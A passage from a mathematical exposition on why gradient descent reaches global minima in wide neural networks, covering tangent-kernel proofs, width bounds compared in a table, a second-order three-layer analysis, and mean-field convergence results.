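with inputs of length 1, output weights fixed at random signs, and hidden weights that start as standard Gaussian vectors. Entry $(j,k)$ of the tangent kernel is $x_j^\top x_k$ times the share of units that are on for both examples. As $m$ grows, this share approaches a probability that depends only on the angle $\theta_{jk}$ between the inputs. The limiting matrix, as given in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019), has the entries

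$$K_{jk}=x_j^\top x_k\,\frac{\pi-\theta_{jk}}{2\pi}.$$

Its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ plays the role of $\sigma$. Du and colleagues prove that $\lambda_0>0$ whenever no two inputs are parallel. This is a much weaker condition than $\sigma>0$ because it doesn't limit the number of examples. Near-duplicate inputs still make $\lambda_0$ small, but they reduce it less than they reduce $\sigma^2$. For two inputs at a small angle $\theta$, $\lambda_0$ is about $\theta/(2\pi)$, while $\sigma^2$ is about $\theta^2$. For the three inputs in the plane used earlier, $\lambda_0$ is $\tfrac18$, and moving the third input to within 0.1 radian of the first lowers it to about 0.018.

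The proof has three steps, where $q$ is the allowed probability of failure.

1. If $m$ is at least of order $(n^2/\lambda_0^2)\log(n/q)$, the kernel at the random start has smallest eigenvalue at least $\tfrac34\lambda_0$.
2. A unit can switch on or off for example $j$ only after moving a distance of at least $|w_i^\top x_j|$. For Gaussian starting weights, this distance is below $R$ with probability less than $0.8R$. If no unit moves farther than a small constant times $q\lambda_0/n^2$, so few units switch that the smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$.
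3. The factor $1/\sqrt m$ slows every unit down. As long as the eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$, the residuals shrink exponentially, and each unit moves at most $2\sqrt n\,\|\delta_0\|/(\lambda_0\sqrt m)$ in total.

The initial residual vector has length of order $\sqrt{n/q}$. For the distance in step 3 to stay below the limit in step 2, the width has to be at least of order

$$m\ge\frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4q^3}.$$

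Then $\|\delta\|^2$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0t}$, all the way to zero. Gradient descent with small enough steps does the same.

For smooth activations, one bounds second derivatives instead of counting the units that switch. With one hidden layer, the second derivatives of an output with respect to $w_i$ form the block $\frac{a_i}{\sqrt m}\varphi''(w_i^\top x)\,xx^\top$, whose size is of order $1/\sqrt m$. The gradient has $m$ blocks of that size, so its length stays of order 1. Over a ball of fixed radius, the gradients of a wide enough network therefore hardly change, and neither does the kernel. Liu and colleagues extend this to any fixed depth, and to convolutional and residual networks. For $D$ hidden layers and a fixed data set size, however, their width condition grows rapidly as $\lambda_0$ shrinks, like $\lambda_0^{-(6D+4)}$.

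These small second derivatives also limit the negative curvature of the loss to order $\sum_j|\delta_j|/\sqrt m$, which makes the curvature test nearly useless here. If the network is wide enough, every point near the starting weights meets a fixed curvature tolerance, including points with high loss. The squared-activation bound avoids this problem because its output weights have size 1 rather than $1/\sqrt m$.

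Liu and colleagues relax the requirements in two ways. First, the kernel can vary a lot, as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero. For instance, applying a strictly increasing function to the output can cause such variation, but the guarantee still holds if the function's slope stays above a positive constant. Second, for networks that can't fit every label, the gradient inequality only needs to hold wherever the loss exceeds some level, and gradient descent then reaches that level.

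### How wide is wide enough

The sixth power of $n$ comes partly from a deliberately simple proof. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) lowers the requirement to $md\gtrsim n^2$ for smooth activations with bounded derivatives and $\sqrt{md}\gtrsim n^2/d$ for the ReLU. These scalings hold for random inputs of length 1 with $n$ between $d$ and a constant times $d^2$.

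Their data condition uses the same $\sigma$ as the squared-activation theorem. For inputs of length 1, the limiting kernel of a network with activation $\varphi$ is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices with entries $c_r^2(x_j^\top x_k)^{r+1}$, one for each $r\ge0$. The term with $r=1$ contains the squared inner products, which are the entries of $X^\top X$. So, with the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling,

$$\lambda_0\ge\mu^2\sigma^2,\qquad \mu=\mathbb E\big[g\,\varphi'(g)\big],\quad g\sim N(0,1).$$

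For the ReLU, $\mu^2=1/(2\pi)\approx0.16$. If $\sigma=0$, a higher-order term can take over, which explains how these networks can fit more than $d(d+1)/2$ examples.

The table compares the widths for 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions. All rows except the first leave out unknown constants. The last row also leaves out $q$ and uses the largest possible $\lambda_0$, ½.

| Result | Activation | Required width | For $n=1{,}000$, $d=100$ |
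|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | squared | $2d+2$ | 202 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | smooth | $n^2/d$ | 10,000 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | $n^4/d^3$ | 1 million |
| Du and colleagues | ReLU | $n^6/\lambda_0^4$ | $1.6\times10^{19}$ |

The first row also gives a guarantee at every point in weight space, while the others describe runs from random starting weights. Even the second row's requirement is probably much stronger than necessary. In Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's experiments, gradient descent fit the labels once the number of weights exceeded $n$ by a constant factor, which here means a few dozen hidden units.

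### Two hidden layers and a second-order condition

Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018) again use curvature in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*. They train both hidden layers of a three-layer ReLU network and keep the output weights and biases at their random starting values. Let $W$ and $V$ be the changes that training makes to the two hidden layers. If both are small, the output changes mainly through terms linear in $W$ or in $V$, and tangent-kernel proofs keep only these. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also use the term in which $V$ multiplies $W$. Like $uv$ at the origin, this term has zero slope at $W=V=0$, so using it requires a second-order argument.

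The ReLU is linear except at its kink, where it has no second derivative, so Allen-Zhu and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the weights and study the average loss over the noise. Averaged over noise of standard deviation 1, the ReLU has second derivative 0.40 at zero and 0.24 at $\pm1$, so it curves near the kink as well as at it. The noise is large in the second hidden layer. With a million units per layer, the noise in each weight is 87% as large as the weight's random starting value. They expect that practical training doesn't need this smoothing because it is already noisy.

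The theorem makes no assumption about where the labels come from. It compares the loss with OPT, the lowest expected loss that a class of smaller networks with smooth activations can reach. OPT may be high for random labels, in which case the guarantee is weak. The width must be polynomial in the size and complexity of these smaller networks and in the inverse of the target accuracy. At such a width, there are changes $W^*$ and $V^*$ of norm at most 1 whose product term nearly reproduces the best smaller network. This holds at the random start and at every point training reaches.

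Allen-Zhu and colleagues add this product without disturbing the rest by giving each first-layer unit a random sign. They collect the signs in a diagonal matrix $\Sigma$, then move $W$ by $\sqrt\eta\,\Sigma W^*$ and $V$ by $\sqrt\eta\,V^*\Sigma$. Every sign appears twice in the product $V^*\Sigma\,\Sigma W^*$ and cancels, which adds $\eta$ times the good network's output. Terms in which $\Sigma$ appears once average to zero and are small when there are many units. The squared-activation proof used a similar move, with coefficients chosen so that the first-order effects cancelled exactly.

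Because the loss is convex in the outputs, mixing a share $\eta$ of the good network's output into the current output lowers the loss by about $\eta$ times the gap between the two losses. To first order, this mixing combines two changes, adding $\eta$ times the good output and shrinking the current output by the factor $1-\eta$, so at least one of them must lower the loss. The lemma states this for the smoothed loss plus a penalty on the size of $W$ and $V$. As long as this objective exceeds $(1+\gamma)\,\mathrm{OPT}$ by a fixed margin, where $\gamma$ is a constant of at most ¼, one of the two changes lowers it by at least a fraction $\eta\gamma/4$ of its value.

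If the random move reduces the objective, the Hessian must have a clearly negative eigenvalue, because averaging over the signs cancels the gradient's contribution and leaves only curvature to produce the decrease. With the lemma's constants, the smallest eigenvalue is at most $-\gamma/4$ times the objective, whatever the gradient is. If shrinking reduces the objective instead, the Hessian may have no clearly negative eigenvalue. The algorithm handles that case by gradually lowering a factor that multiplies the network's output, which is a form of weight decay. Allen-Zhu and colleagues summarise the lemma as saying that, after suitable regularisation, every second-order critical point is approximately a global minimum. That is accurate for points where lowering this factor doesn't reduce the objective either. Noisy stochastic gradient descent finds a near-optimal point in polynomial time.

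### Barely changing features

Critics of tangent-kernel results object that the networks in them hardly learn features. In the setting of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, the starting weights have norm about $\sqrt{md}$ and training moves them by at most a constant times $\sqrt n$. At the smallest allowed width, this is a relative change of order $1/\sqrt n$. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features come from the random starting weights. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite test accuracies on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, of 96% for a residual network and 77% for an infinitely wide tangent kernel. The theorems about training error still hold, but this gap suggests that they describe a different kind of training from the one that makes networks useful.

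The objection still partly applies to the three-layer analysis. Enough second-layer units switch on or off during training to change the output substantially, but the second layer's weights start with norm about $\sqrt m$, and the analysis allows them to move by at most about 1.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that features, suitably defined, do change during training in this regime, contrary to the claim that they stay fixed. Each unit's change vanishes as the width grows, but infinitely many such changes can add up to a noticeable effect. This is compatible with the convergence proofs, which use only the fact that individual weights barely move.

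The required width also depends on the scale of the starting weights. If they are multiplied by $\kappa < 1$, units sit closer to their switching points, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* states the theorem of Du and colleagues with a width $1/\kappa^2$ times as large. At a fixed width, small enough starting weights therefore fall outside the guarantee, and training can miss the global minimum, as it did for the penalised loss in the examples of Boursier and colleagues.

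### Recent results with less width or more movement

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* requires only one wide layer. If a layer near the output has more hidden units than the number of examples times the number of outputs, the tangent kernel is nonsingular at almost every point. The theorem covers analytic activations such as GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and includes multi-layer transformers. Gradient descent from almost every starting point, after an arbitrarily small rescaling of the layers, reaches a point with a gradient below any chosen tolerance, and $\lambda_{\min}(JJ^\top)$ is positive at every step. The weights may move far from where they started. Under some further assumptions about the architecture and the starting weights, the step size doesn't have to shrink with the largest width.

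However, the eigenvalue has no positive lower bound, so the loss may stay high. Each step multiplies the loss by a factor below 1, but if the factors approach 1 quickly, their product doesn't go to zero. For example, the product of $1-1/s^2$ over all $s\ge2$ is ½. This happens in the sigmoid example, where gradient flow from any point close enough to the bad minimum stays nearby, with average loss at least $\tfrac19$, even though the kernel is nonsingular at almost every point there.

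Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, let the features move by dividing the sum over units by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$. Each unit then contributes so little that units have to move a distance of order 1 to change the output. At infinite width, the network becomes a probability distribution over units, and training moves this distribution. They prove that if gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. The result covers common smooth activations, including sigmoid, tanh and GELU, and a single attention layer, with extra conditions that depend on the case.

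The starting distribution must put some units near every possible setting of the weights. Suppose the flow converged to a distribution that isn't a global minimum. Petit and colleagues construct an escape region, a set of units whose output weights would keep growing in a direction that lowers the loss, even if the rest of the network changed slightly. Some units start where they can reach that region, and their weights would grow without limit, which contradicts convergence. The bad minimum in the sigmoid example has no such units, because all its units compute the same constant.

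The theorem assumes convergence and gives neither a rate nor a sufficient finite width. Petit and colleagues cite one result by Chen and colleagues that gives a rate in the same scaling, for wide two-layer networks with fixed output weights. That result requires linearly independent inputs, so it covers at most $d$ examples, which a linear function could already fit.
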